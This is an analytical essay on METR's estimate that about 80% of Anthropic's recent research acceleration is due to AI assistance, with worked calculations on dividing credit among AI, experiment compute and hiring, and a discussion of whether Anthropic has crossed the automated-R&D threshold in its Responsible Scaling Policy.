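METR attributes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI assistance, and presents this figure as a guess. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old pace, an 80% share means it would still improve them 1.2 times as fast as before without AI assistance. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, the same share leaves a pace of 1.06 without AI, and if it is 3 times, a pace of 1.4. So even if the 80% is right, working out how much faster AI is making progress also requires knowing the size of the acceleration.

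Among the other possible causes, METR most firmly rules out faster growth in training compute. Outsiders can only estimate this from prices and similar proxies, so METR's inside access helped here. The finding does not rule out Tadepalli's explanation, an expansion of experiment compute.

METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a time.

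The claim therefore applies only to a particular date. Suppose the invented company, which used to gain 10 points a year, speeds up to a pace of 20. At first, a new training method accounts for 6 of the extra 10 points and AI for 4. A year later, the method is nearly used up and accounts for 2, while AI accounts for 8. AI's share of the extra pace is now 80%, but if the change was gradual, AI produced only about 60% of the extra progress over the year. METR's 80% likewise describes the pace in October 2026. It doesn't mean that AI produced 80% of Anthropic's gains above its old trend since October 2025.

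Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Readers can still ask whether 80% is plausible, by working backwards to the researcher uplift it would need. Take the company from the last section, whose effective compute used to double five times a year, with three doublings from software and two from training compute. It now manages ten. Training compute still supplies two, given METR's finding, so software supplies eight. If AI accounts for 80% of the five extra doublings, the company would have six without it, four of them from software. AI assistance has therefore doubled software progress, from four to eight. By Greenblatt's formula, that takes an uplift of

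2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5

The 3.5× figure is the increase in uplift since the comparison period, when researchers already had some help from AI. METR estimated from its survey that this help was about 1.3× in March 2025, so the total uplift compared with having no AI would be about 4.6× (3.5 × 1.3). The table repeats the calculation for other values. The AI share is (8 − 8 / U^0.55) / 5, where U is the increase in uplift.

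| Uplift compared with no AI | Increase since the comparison period | Doublings a year without the increase | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 32% |
| 3.3 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 63% |
| 4.6 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 80% |
| 7.8 | 6 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 11.7 | 9 | 4.4 | 112% |

A share above 100% means that without the extra help the company would have fallen below its old pace, which could happen if ideas are getting harder to find.

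An uplift of 4.6 for October 2026 is quite believable. It is well below the 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported, but above Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5, which would put the AI share just under half. Kwa's estimate, however, was for the spring and covered only coding agents. The uplift required is probably higher than 4.6, because the table doesn't account for the harder problems a company reaches sooner when it progresses faster. The calculation also assumes that experiment compute grew at its usual rate. If Anthropic expanded it faster than that, AI would account for less of the faster progress.

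All this makes a majority share plausible but does little to distinguish 60% from 80%, because a small change in the assumed uplift moves the share by more than 20 percentage points. "Probably most of it" is a better one-line summary of METR's result than the number.

### AI as an assistant

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

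Such a system can still be responsible for most of a doubling, since help with code, experiments and analysis saves a great deal of time even when people choose the direction. But the finding means that companies could make further gains by handing over parts of the work that people still do, as well as by building AI that is better at research. If people already had little to do, further gains would have to come from better AI.

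Lorica reports that METR could see nothing obvious that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further in the coming year. This is the conclusion that matters most for forecasts, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and there is little public evidence for it.

Davidson argues that we can reject the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because labour has already made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of chips. He thinks compute could still become a limit somewhat later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, which would slow progress if training runs stopped growing, but he counts METR's finding as evidence against that.

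His first point is weaker than it looks once we apply the 80%. In the example, AI has to make software progress only 2 times as fast, not 2.67 times. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes labour and experiment compute strong complements, the formula from the last section becomes

software acceleration = 1 / (0.55 / U + 0.45)

An uplift increase of 11 gives exactly 2. The staff's reported 12, divided by the earlier 1.3, is an increase of about 9 and gives 1.96. So METR's estimates and the staff's reports are both compatible with compute already being a severe constraint. If it is, the company could go from ten doublings a year to just under eleven before reaching the limit of 2.2 from the last section, and would then need to buy more chips to speed up further.

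That interpretation isn't the most likely one, and METR saw internal evidence about bottlenecks that counted against it, but readers can't rule it out from the public figures alone.

Davidson also points out that the acceleration still needs explaining if AI's share of it is in doubt. If AI labour didn't cause the faster progress, ordinary research effort must have been yielding more than people thought, which would also strengthen a feedback loop in which AI later does the research. Someone who doubts the 80% figure therefore has reason to expect automation to arrive more slowly but have a larger effect once it does.

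### What a reader can check

The redactions don't affect all of METR's conclusions equally.

| Conclusion | What is public | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The index is rising 1.9 times as fast | The scores on METR's chart, including some for unnamed unreleased models, and the results of alternative analyses | Most of the benchmarks behind the index, which are internal |
| Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast | METR's estimate and its range | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
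| About 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI | The figure and METR's warning that it is very uncertain | The reasons for it |
| No obvious bottleneck over the next year | The conclusion | Details of the bottlenecks and of forecasts for future models |

Anyone can redraw the chart, as dprkay did, and argue about its jumps and slopes, but readers have no comparable data for checking the 80% figure. Cotra works at METR, but she has not seen the unredacted report either. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

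METR called the redacted material the most informative evidence it had, but also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that this material makes a stronger case than the public chart. He may be right, but evidence can be informative without all supporting the same conclusion. A full version of the report might narrow the range for the AI share without changing its midpoint, or might give competent readers more specific points to disagree about.

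METR's record is one reason to think it reported its views honestly. Another is that it publicly criticised the redactions, which it notes could lead companies to refuse it access in future. Its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, published the same day, also disagreed with the company on one important point. These are weaker reasons to think that about two and a half people could, in eleven weeks, separate causes that Anthropic's own researchers find hard to separate.

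Some cross-checks don't need Anthropic's permission. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research, and found that these skills were improving rapidly while becoming harder to measure. Other evaluators can test the same models. Such results can confirm that the models are getting better at research tasks, which must be true if the 80% figure is right, but they can't show how much Anthropic's staff gained from the models. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. A second evaluator with the same access as METR would also help, particularly one who recorded an estimate of AI's share before hearing METR's.

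METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped this partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been useful even if everything else stayed secret, because a company that moves chips from safety to capabilities can improve its models faster without more total compute or better AI assistance. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic did this. But before giving AI 80% of the credit, one would mainly want to know how much computing power Anthropic's capabilities researchers had for experiments and how quickly that was growing.

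## Dividing the credit among AI, compute and people

Even with full records of Anthropic's chips and staff, there would be no single correct percentage of the gain to credit to AI. In the production function, research labour and experiment compute multiply each other, so part of any gain exists only because both grew. An analyst has to decide how to divide the credit for that part.

Suppose that AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, and that the company also has four times the experiment compute it would otherwise have had. With Greenblatt's exponents,

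4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 2.14 × 1.87 = 4

Software progress goes from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. If the two increases are added one at a time, AI's share of that gain depends on which comes first.

| Order | Gain credited to AI | Gain credited to compute | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, then the chips | 2.14 − 1 = 1.14 | 4 − 2.14 = 1.86 | 38% |
| The chips first, then AI | 4 − 1.87 = 2.13 | 1.87 − 1 = 0.87 | 71% |

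The gain from adding AI last equals the loss from removing it from the finished company, so the company would lose 71% of its gain without AI. It would lose 62% (1.86 / 3) without the extra chips. The two losses add up to 133% because each includes the part of the gain that needed both inputs.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives shares that add up to 100%. The analyst lists every order in which the contributors could join, notes how much each one adds when it joins, and averages each contributor's additions across the orders. With two contributors there are two orders, so AI gets (1.14 + 2.13) / 2 = 1.64, or about 55% of the gain. With three contributors there would be six orders to average.

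For this formula, counting in doublings gives the same shares whichever input is counted first. Software progress doubled twice, and labour accounted for 1.1 of those doublings (2 × 0.55), or 55%. But counting in doublings also changes what the share means. The invented company's pace rose from 10 points a year to 20, and would have risen only to 14 without AI. By subtraction, AI's share of that increase is 60%. In doublings, it is log(20/14) / log(20/10), or 51%.

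The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a bonus, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a company lost its AI tools. To predict that, an analyst needs to estimate how much progress would be lost without the tools and state what they assume about the company's chips.

### Faster researchers need more chips

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that METR's 80% is too high because labour and experiment compute would have grown together. If labour quadruples while compute stays the same, the formula makes each extra chip worth 2.14 times as much as before (4^0.55). A company that had about the right number of chips would then have too few. If the price per chip stays the same, it should keep adding chips until its experiment compute has quadrupled too.

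METR's published interview notes suggest that Anthropic's researchers are running more experiments. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a researcher as saying that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but that with Mythos Preview implementing them took almost no time. Another researcher described colleagues who could "spam 10 ideas" at an internal agent system. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, cites a researcher who says that only ideas and compute now hold them up, not code. OpenAI also reports that its experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and notes that its available compute had grown significantly too.

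According to Barlark, Tadepalli divides METR's 80% between AI and compute in the ratio of the exponents:

AI: 80% × 0.55 = 44%

Experiment compute: 80% × 0.45 = 36%

The other 20% stays with whatever else sped Anthropic up.

The company from the last section went from five doublings a year to ten. AI accounts for four of the extra five because it raised software progress from four doublings to eight. With experiment compute on its old path, doubling software progress took a 3.5-fold increase in uplift. If compute grows in step with uplift, each only has to double (2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2).

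| What the company loses | Doublings a year | Part of the speed-up that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | none |
| The extra AI help, but not the chips | 7.5 | 51% |
| The extra chips, but not the AI help | 7.9 | 43% |
| Both | 6 | 80% |

Averaging the two orders gives AI 44% and compute 36%, the same division as Tadepalli's. So even if he is right about the chips, his claim that AI's share is below half depends on how he divides the joint gain. Removing AI help but keeping the chips would have eliminated slightly more than half of the speed-up.

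His argument also makes METR's result easier to reconcile with other evidence. If researchers already had an uplift of about 1.3 in the comparison period, a further doubling brings it to 2.6, close to Kwa's central estimate for the spring. Without the extra chips, they would have needed an uplift of 4.6.

The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is that Anthropic hasn't published how fast its experiment compute grew, so he infers the growth from what a sensible company would do. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which he attributes to Anthropic's ability to add more. But a company that already had spare chips wouldn't have a bottleneck either.

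It is also unclear whether METR's 80% includes the effect of extra experiment compute. If METR had already excluded that effect, multiplying by 0.55 would remove it twice. METR could clarify this in one sentence if Anthropic agreed.

### Would compute have kept up?

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that the thousandth extra chip costs no more than the first. He accepts that this is probably false. A company has to buy extra chips or take them from training runs and paying customers, and it will give up the least valuable uses first. Let m be the factor by which the cost of the next chip rises each time experiment compute doubles. A company that adds chips only while they are worth their cost will then choose

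experiment compute = uplift^(0.55 / (0.55 + log₂ m))

The table applies this to a fourfold uplift. It measures shares in doublings, so that order doesn't matter.

| Cost increase per doubling (m) | Growth in experiment compute | AI share of what AI and compute achieved together | AI share of the whole speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant cost) | 4.0× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 | 2.8× | 63% | 50% |
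| 1.5 | 2.0× | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 | 1.5× | 81% | 64% |
| 4 | 1.3× | 85% | 68% |

Barlark reports that, by Tadepalli's own numbers, AI reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. That matches the fourth row, but only as a share of what AI and compute achieved together. METR attributes 20% of the total to other causes, so AI's share of the total is 80% of the remaining 80%, or 64%. Steep costs alone therefore can't restore METR's figure.

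But a cost increase of just 15% per doubling is enough to bring AI's share up to 50%, which would overturn "less than half". Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figure, but Todd found that the price of renting chips rose by about 30% in four months, so the supply of extra chips was limited.

Tadepalli counters that if labour and compute are complements, as the interviews suggest, AI's share stays under 75% even when the cost quadruples with every doubling, compared with 85% in the table. This is because chips are worth buying even at a very high price when researchers can do little without them.

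Anthropic may have wanted more experiment compute but been unable to move it quickly enough. For AI to get credit for 80% of the joint gain, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. With a fourfold uplift, experiment compute would have grown only about 1.5-fold. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if AI companies were that slow, since he thinks they worry about compute allocation every month.

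An episode at OpenAI supports him. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use of chips for other models offset about 85% of the decline. A company can evidently move research chips between projects within days. Taking chips from customers or waiting for a new data centre is slower, so the objection is stronger if Anthropic's research division as a whole was short of chips.

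The exponents matter too. If compute keeps pace with labour, AI's share of the whole speed-up is 80% of the labour exponent:

| Labour exponent | AI share of the whole speed-up |
|---|---|
| One third | 27% |
| 0.55 | 44% |
| 0.7 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 72% |

To get near METR's 80%, the exponents would have to be about 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, which Tadepalli calls implausible. He cites Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, which would put the labour exponent below 0.55. But Greenblatt considers a labour exponent of 0.7 somewhat plausible, which is enough to give AI more than half the credit.

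Tadepalli has a good case that AI's direct share is well below 80%, provided METR's figure includes the extra chips. His case that it is below half is much weaker. Estimates from about 40% to 65% are easy to defend, depending on the exponents and the cost of chips.

### Credit for chips that AI gave a reason to buy

Tadepalli suggests a charitable reading of METR, in which AI gets credit for the extra experiment compute because the chips were of little use until AI had sped up the researchers. On this reading, a world without the AI assistance would also lack the chips, and 80% is the right answer. He and METR would then agree about what happened at Anthropic and disagree only about how to label part of it.

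The reading requires some knowledge of why Anthropic had the chips. Those it bought because its researchers had more ideas to test clearly belong to the effects of AI assistance. But late in 2025 Anthropic also began using Project Rainier, an Amazon cluster planned to reach about a million chips. Amazon had announced it in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code, so coding agents can't have been the reason for building it. (They could still have been the reason for giving more of it to experiments.)

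If customers pay more for Claude and Anthropic spends the money on chips, AI has caused the purchase as a product, not as a research assistant. Anthropic would have bought the same chips if its own researchers had never used Claude, so an analyst measuring the effect of AI assistance should keep those chips in the imagined world without that assistance.

In the ten-doublings example, experiment compute doubled relative to its old path. Suppose that half of that doubling would have come anyway, from earlier orders and higher revenue. Without the AI assistance, experiment compute would still have been 1.41 times its old level:

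software progress without AI = 4 × 1.41^0.45 = 4.7 doublings a year

AI share = (10 − 6.7) / 5 = 66%

That is between the 51% if all the extra chips are left in place and the 80% if they are all removed. Anthropic could use the purchasing records as a basis for choosing a figure in that range.

Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for regulating research compute, and Barlark connects it with caps that the AI Futures Project has proposed. That case doesn't depend on how much of the credit for the chips goes to AI. In the example, a cap that held experiment compute to its old path would have removed 43% of the speed-up either way. Evidence that researchers can replace large experiments with small ones would weaken the case for a cap.

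### The chips that run the agents

AI agents also need chips, and it isn't obvious whether to count those as labour or as compute. The amounts are no longer small. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents rose a hundredfold over six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%.

Suppose a company's research compute doubles from 100 units to 200, while the share used by agents rises from 0.2% to 20%. Agents now use 40 units, and experiments have gone from 99.8 units to 160. If AI gives researchers an uplift of 3, the two ways of counting are

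only the chips that run experiments: 3^0.55 × 1.6^0.45 = 2.26

all research chips: 3^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2.50

The second calculation counts the agents twice, once through their work in the uplift of 3 and again by treating their chips as if they were running experiments. It also lowers AI's share of the gain, measured in doublings, from 74% to 66%. Anyone who uses Greenblatt's formula with a company's figure for total "research compute" should subtract the agents' chips first.

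The chips that run AI agents belong with labour in the formula, because the agents do work that people would otherwise do, but for a regulator who wants to limit chips, they are compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat them as a separate input, inference compute, alongside labour, experiment compute and the capability of the models. This is the best option if the data exist, because it distinguishes uplift due to better models from uplift due to running more copies of the same model.

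Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the researchers' agent use at the prices an outside customer would pay. A hundredfold rise in six months is also a doubling about every four weeks, but it measures agents' share of research compute instead of a dollar value. A share that has reached 10% can double only three more times. After that, agents' compute can grow only as fast as the company's total research compute. This matters for forecasts because some of the uplift gained in 2026 comes from a shift that can't be repeated.

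A company could separate the effect of better models from that of more compute by giving some teams its newest model but only as much compute for agents as they used six months earlier. The speedup these teams kept would come from the better model, and the rest from the additional compute.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their AI research is done by AI, and includes a first snapshot of both. To be useful for attribution, the compute figures would need to separate running agents from running experiments, and start before the speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a similar breakdown of research spending into people, data, experiments and running AI.

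### When each model helps build the next

Today's AI assistant is good partly because earlier assistants helped build it, so the credit given to AI also depends on how far back the comparison goes. The calculations so far consider only whether a company has AI assistance today.

Suppose that people working alone add 10 points to a capability index with each new model, and that an AI assistant increases this gain by 20% for every 10 points it scores above 100. A company starts with a model at 110 and builds three more, each with help from the previous one. The gains are 12, 14.4 and 17.3 points, increasing because each assistant is better than the last.

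| Help removed | First new model | Second | Third | Points lost by the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122.0 | 136.4 | 153.7 | none |
| Only the starting model's | 120.0 | 134.0 | 150.8 | 2.9 |
| Only the first new model's | 122.0 | 132.0 | 148.4 | 5.3 |
| Only the second new model's | 122.0 | 136.4 | 146.4 | 7.3 |
| All of it | 120.0 | 130.0 | 140.0 | 13.7 |

The loss is 7.3 points if today's assistance is removed, and 13.7 if all past assistance is removed as well. The starting model added only 2 points directly, but its full effect was 2.9 because it made every later assistant a little better. As with labour and chips, the three separate losses add up to more than the combined loss (15.4 points compared with 13.7), because some of each gain needed help from more than one generation.

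An estimate of how much the company would slow down if it lost its agents tomorrow should remove only today's help. In a history of how the company got to 153.7, earlier help counts too. Using 13.7 for today's agents alone would overstate their contribution by nearly a factor of two.

A real company also runs out of easy ideas, and this can reverse which comparison makes AI look more important. In the earlier model based on Cotra's exponents, software progress ran at 2.5 times its old pace for four months, after which improvements had become 1.73 times as hard to find. If the assistance disappeared at that point, the staff would face those harder problems alone, and software progress would fall to 0.58 of its old pace (1 / 1.73). AI's share of the software speed-up would be

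(2.5 − 0.58) / (2.5 − 1) = 128%

If the extra assistance had never existed, the company would still be working on the easier problems at its old pace, and the share would be 100%. A share above 100% correctly measures the effect of losing the tools now, but it's a confusing way to describe the past year.

Assistance can also produce an improvement that remains after the assistance is removed. Zinner describes an experiment on a small model and its "harness" (the prompts, tools and rules it works with). When the model failed a training task, researchers let it try again with specially designed harnesses, then trained it on the successful attempts. With only its original harness, the trained model succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 53% after ordinary training and 40% before training.

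Some of AI's work only solves problems that AI created. Anthropic went from merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, which overwhelmed the system that stores and merges its code. Claude helped build a replacement, while a team of seven people made the design decisions and reviewed every change. A list of AI's achievements shouldn't count the new system as a separate gain from the extra code, because Anthropic wouldn't have needed it without AI-written code.

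A fast pace alone doesn't show that this compounding is happening. As Zinner points out, a much better tool that never improved again would also raise the pace of progress and keep it at the higher level. In the example, a fixed assistant at the starting model's level would give gains of 12, 12 and 12 instead of 12, 14.4 and 17.3. Telling the two cases apart takes several generations of models, or an experiment that gives similar teams assistants of different ages.

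### Ideas that people and AI produce together

Cheap experiments change which human ideas succeed. Imagine a researcher with 20 long shots, each with a 5% chance of working. Writing the code by hand, she has time to try five of them this quarter. With agents, and four times the chips, she can try all 20. Her chances of at least one success are

by hand: 1 − 0.95^5 = 23%

with agents and chips: 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

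Interviews like Anthropic's would record a success as human research, even if she would never have tested the idea without the agents.

Several shares for AI are defensible here. Removing the agents cuts her chance from 64% to 23%, so by this measure AI is responsible for about 65% of her chance. But the extra 41 points also depend on the extra chips, and splitting the credit for them equally between agents and chips leaves AI with 32% of the total chance. The 41 points depend on her ideas as well. If she is counted as a third contributor, the Shapley value divides the points into three equal parts, and AI's share falls to 22%.

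When dividing credit for an acceleration, it usually makes sense to leave out the researcher, because she was already having ideas before progress sped up. There would be no progress without her, but she doesn't explain why it got faster if her ideas are no better or more numerous than before.

People explain part of an acceleration if a company hires unusually fast or someone makes a rare breakthrough. Zinner reports that one Anthropic employee told METR's interviewers that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. In the production function, hiring and AI both increase labour. Suppose the fourfold increase in labour from the start of this section came from a threefold uplift from AI and an effective staff a third larger than the company's usual growth would have provided (3 × 1.33 = 4). Measured in doublings, labour's 55% then divides into 44% for AI and 11% for hiring.

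People can also share the credit when a model supplies the central idea. In the minimum spanning tree proof, AI generated the main ideas, but people had made the problem famous, and three people checked and simplified the result. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If an agent finds an excellent answer to a person's well-chosen question, removing either contribution might lose the whole result, so each could be given 100% of the credit.

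It is more useful to compare what would have replaced each contribution. A colleague might have picked a similar problem a week later, while it might have taken two years for anyone else to find the answer. Or the answer might have been routine, and any of several models would have found it once someone asked the right question. The effect of losing a contribution is then a delay, which an investigator can estimate by giving the problem to other people and older models that haven't already seen the solution.

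### What a claim about AI's share has to state

A percentage such as 80% means little until its author has stated:

- which measure of progress sped up, by how much, and compared with which earlier period
- whether the share applies to the pace on a particular date or to all the extra progress since the speed-up began
- which assistance is missing from the comparison: today's tools, everything added since the earlier period, or all AI help there has ever been
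- what happens to chips and hiring in the world without it, including purchases the company made because of AI
- whether the chips that run agents count as labour, as compute or separately
- whether the share is a loss from removing AI or an average over several orders, and who else is in the division
- how much the answer changes under other reasonable exponents and costs

A fuller version of the claim about Anthropic might be that in October 2026 its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If Anthropic had lost the AI help added since the earlier period, and the experiment compute it added because of that help, about 80% of the speed-up would have disappeared, or roughly half if it had kept that compute. The estimate of one half depends on Greenblatt's exponents, on compute having grown in step with uplift, and on METR having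 included the added compute in its 80%. Anthropic and METR could replace all three assumptions with better information.

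## Judging a threshold that depends on the cause

Anthropic has to make choices like these when it checks itself against its own safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

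- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect, and double the fastest extended rate it has observed, in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI research.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff, compute or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

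Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). A rate is "extended" if it lasted for at least three generations of models.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't require Anthropic to stop development. Whatever its rivals do, the company plans stronger security, full logs of critical development work and regular tests of its models' behaviour. It commits to delaying development only in particular situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

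The most definite consequence is that outsiders gain a right to the evidence only after Anthropic has decided that its models have crossed the threshold, which is the decision they needed the evidence to check. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Once its models cross the threshold, it must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy of any report whose public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review earlier, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

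### Twice which rate?

The July version explicitly excludes the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose the invented company still gains 10 index points a year, as it always has, but would now gain only 4 without AI. AI is making its progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the company hasn't sped up. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because whatever is slowing the company down might keep cancelling out the help from AI.

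That revision took effect a week before the August Risk Report's coverage date. Anthropic had already clarified the threshold in April after readers found it unclear, and it concedes that the idea is hard to turn into a test. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is harder to follow but acceptable. He has a more general worry, because he expects a company that crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. In this case, the revision's timing looks worse than its effect, since METR's later finding at Anthropic was not a steady pace of progress sustained by AI.

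The wording still leaves a gap that could decide the verdict. By METR's November estimates, Anthropic's pace was about 2 times the old one, and would have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI:

compared with the past: 2 / 1 = 2

compared with today's pace without AI: 2 / 1.2 = 1.67

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also infer from METR's figures that AI is progressing about 1.7 times as fast. If "the rate we'd expect" means today's rate without AI, Anthropic has not reached a doubling. With an 80% share, it would need 2.67 times its old pace (2.67 / 1.33 = 2). If the phrase means the rate expected from the old trend, twice the old pace is enough.

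The July revision supports the stricter reading, because Anthropic wrote it to add a comparison with the past to the existing comparison with a world without AI. But the condition about causes supports the looser reading. If AI had to double the pace by itself, also requiring that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling would add little. Anthropic could settle the question with a worked example like its 81-fold one.

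The baseline matters too. METR used Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest extended pace without significant AI contributions. Correcting for the AI help researchers already had in those months lowers the baseline, and using the fastest stretch raises it. The table uses the recent slope of 29 points a year from dprkay's redrawing of METR's chart.

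| Baseline | Points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Average from March 2024 to October 2025 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| The same average with early AI help removed | 14.1 | 2.1 |
| Fastest stretch of three generations (invented figure) | 18 | 1.6 |

The second row assumes an uplift of 1.3 throughout the period, Greenblatt's exponents, and software supplying 60% of progress. The third row is only an illustration, but a search for the fastest stretch tends to find one that noise has exaggerated. A model that happens to score two points too high makes the stretch ending with it look faster. Anthropic could avoid this by naming its baseline models and slope before the next assessment.

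It is also unclear whose progress counts. METR's estimate was 1.9 for Anthropic's models but 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

### How sure does anyone have to be?

The policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause of a doubling. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% would both meet this condition, so the dispute about how to divide credit between AI and chips hardly affects it, though it may matter for forecasts.

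The condition about pace sets no standard of proof. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which, taken at face value, leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. Anthropic therefore couldn't prove that the ratio is below 2, nor could a critic prove that it is above. Anthropic has crossed the threshold if the test is whether a doubling is plausible, but narrowly hasn't if the test is whether a doubling is more likely than not.

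More analysis of the same scores won't settle the matter. Brinsa reports that METR got its wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

For an early warning, it makes sense to put the burden of proof on Anthropic. A false alarm would lead Anthropic to do some security work it already plans and undergo an outside review, while a missed alarm would leave it and everyone else less prepared for a period of much faster AI progress. This argument would be weaker if crossing the threshold forced the company to stop training models.

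### What Anthropic has said

| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the report | Best estimate just below 2, but a higher figure is plausible |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Autumn | System card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 times as fast |
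| Early November | Stock-market filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. One of them was Model 2, which the company was using internally and, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), did not plan to release. Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company can evidently make a model much better at the company's research while raising its score on the general index only slightly. If that became common, the index would understate how close the company was to automating its research.

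News reports described the August finding using two different comparisons, which the policy conflates. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. SiliconANGLE instead compared the current pace with the pace before AI sped up research, and quoted Anthropic as "less confident" than before that the pace had not doubled.

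According to Brinsa, the private version was less reassuring. Anthropic thought its best estimate, just below 2, was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public version omitted that sentence, which contains no training method or customer name, so it is hard to see what trade secret the omission protected.

METR read the private version during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which it regards as an early warning. These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

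Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". On an index that used to rise 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, while Anthropic's scores for single models are uncertain by several points. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true of that indicator, but it implied a distinction that the evidence couldn't support.

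The later system cards gave lower figures. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the Opus 5.5 card, and about 1.7 from the Haiku card. Anthropic's private estimate was already close to 2 in the summer, but someone who read only public documents would have seen 1.5, then 1.7, then METR's 1.9, and might have concluded that the acceleration was growing quickly. Some of the apparent rise came from METR adding unreleased models to the chart, and the 1.5 was a lower bound.

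Cotra quotes the words "may imminently meet" from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Companies hedge in such filings because investors can sue over misleading statements, so "may" is only a weak forecast. But the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. If the company expected one soon, it would arguably have met the condition about pace already.

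### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra thinks the threshold has been met. She takes it to require that progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI automation is a plausible cause. METR found that progress was about twice as fast and credited AI with most of the acceleration, so both conditions appear to hold.

Anthropic has respectable reasons for caution. On the stricter reading, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities in aggregate, and messier work may not have sped up as much. The old rate must have lasted for three generations of models, and it would be odd to compare it with a rate based on a few recent models. Anthropic also wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, so a company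 could accept that AI had doubled its pace of progress and still argue that ideas were running out too fast for the pace to keep rising.

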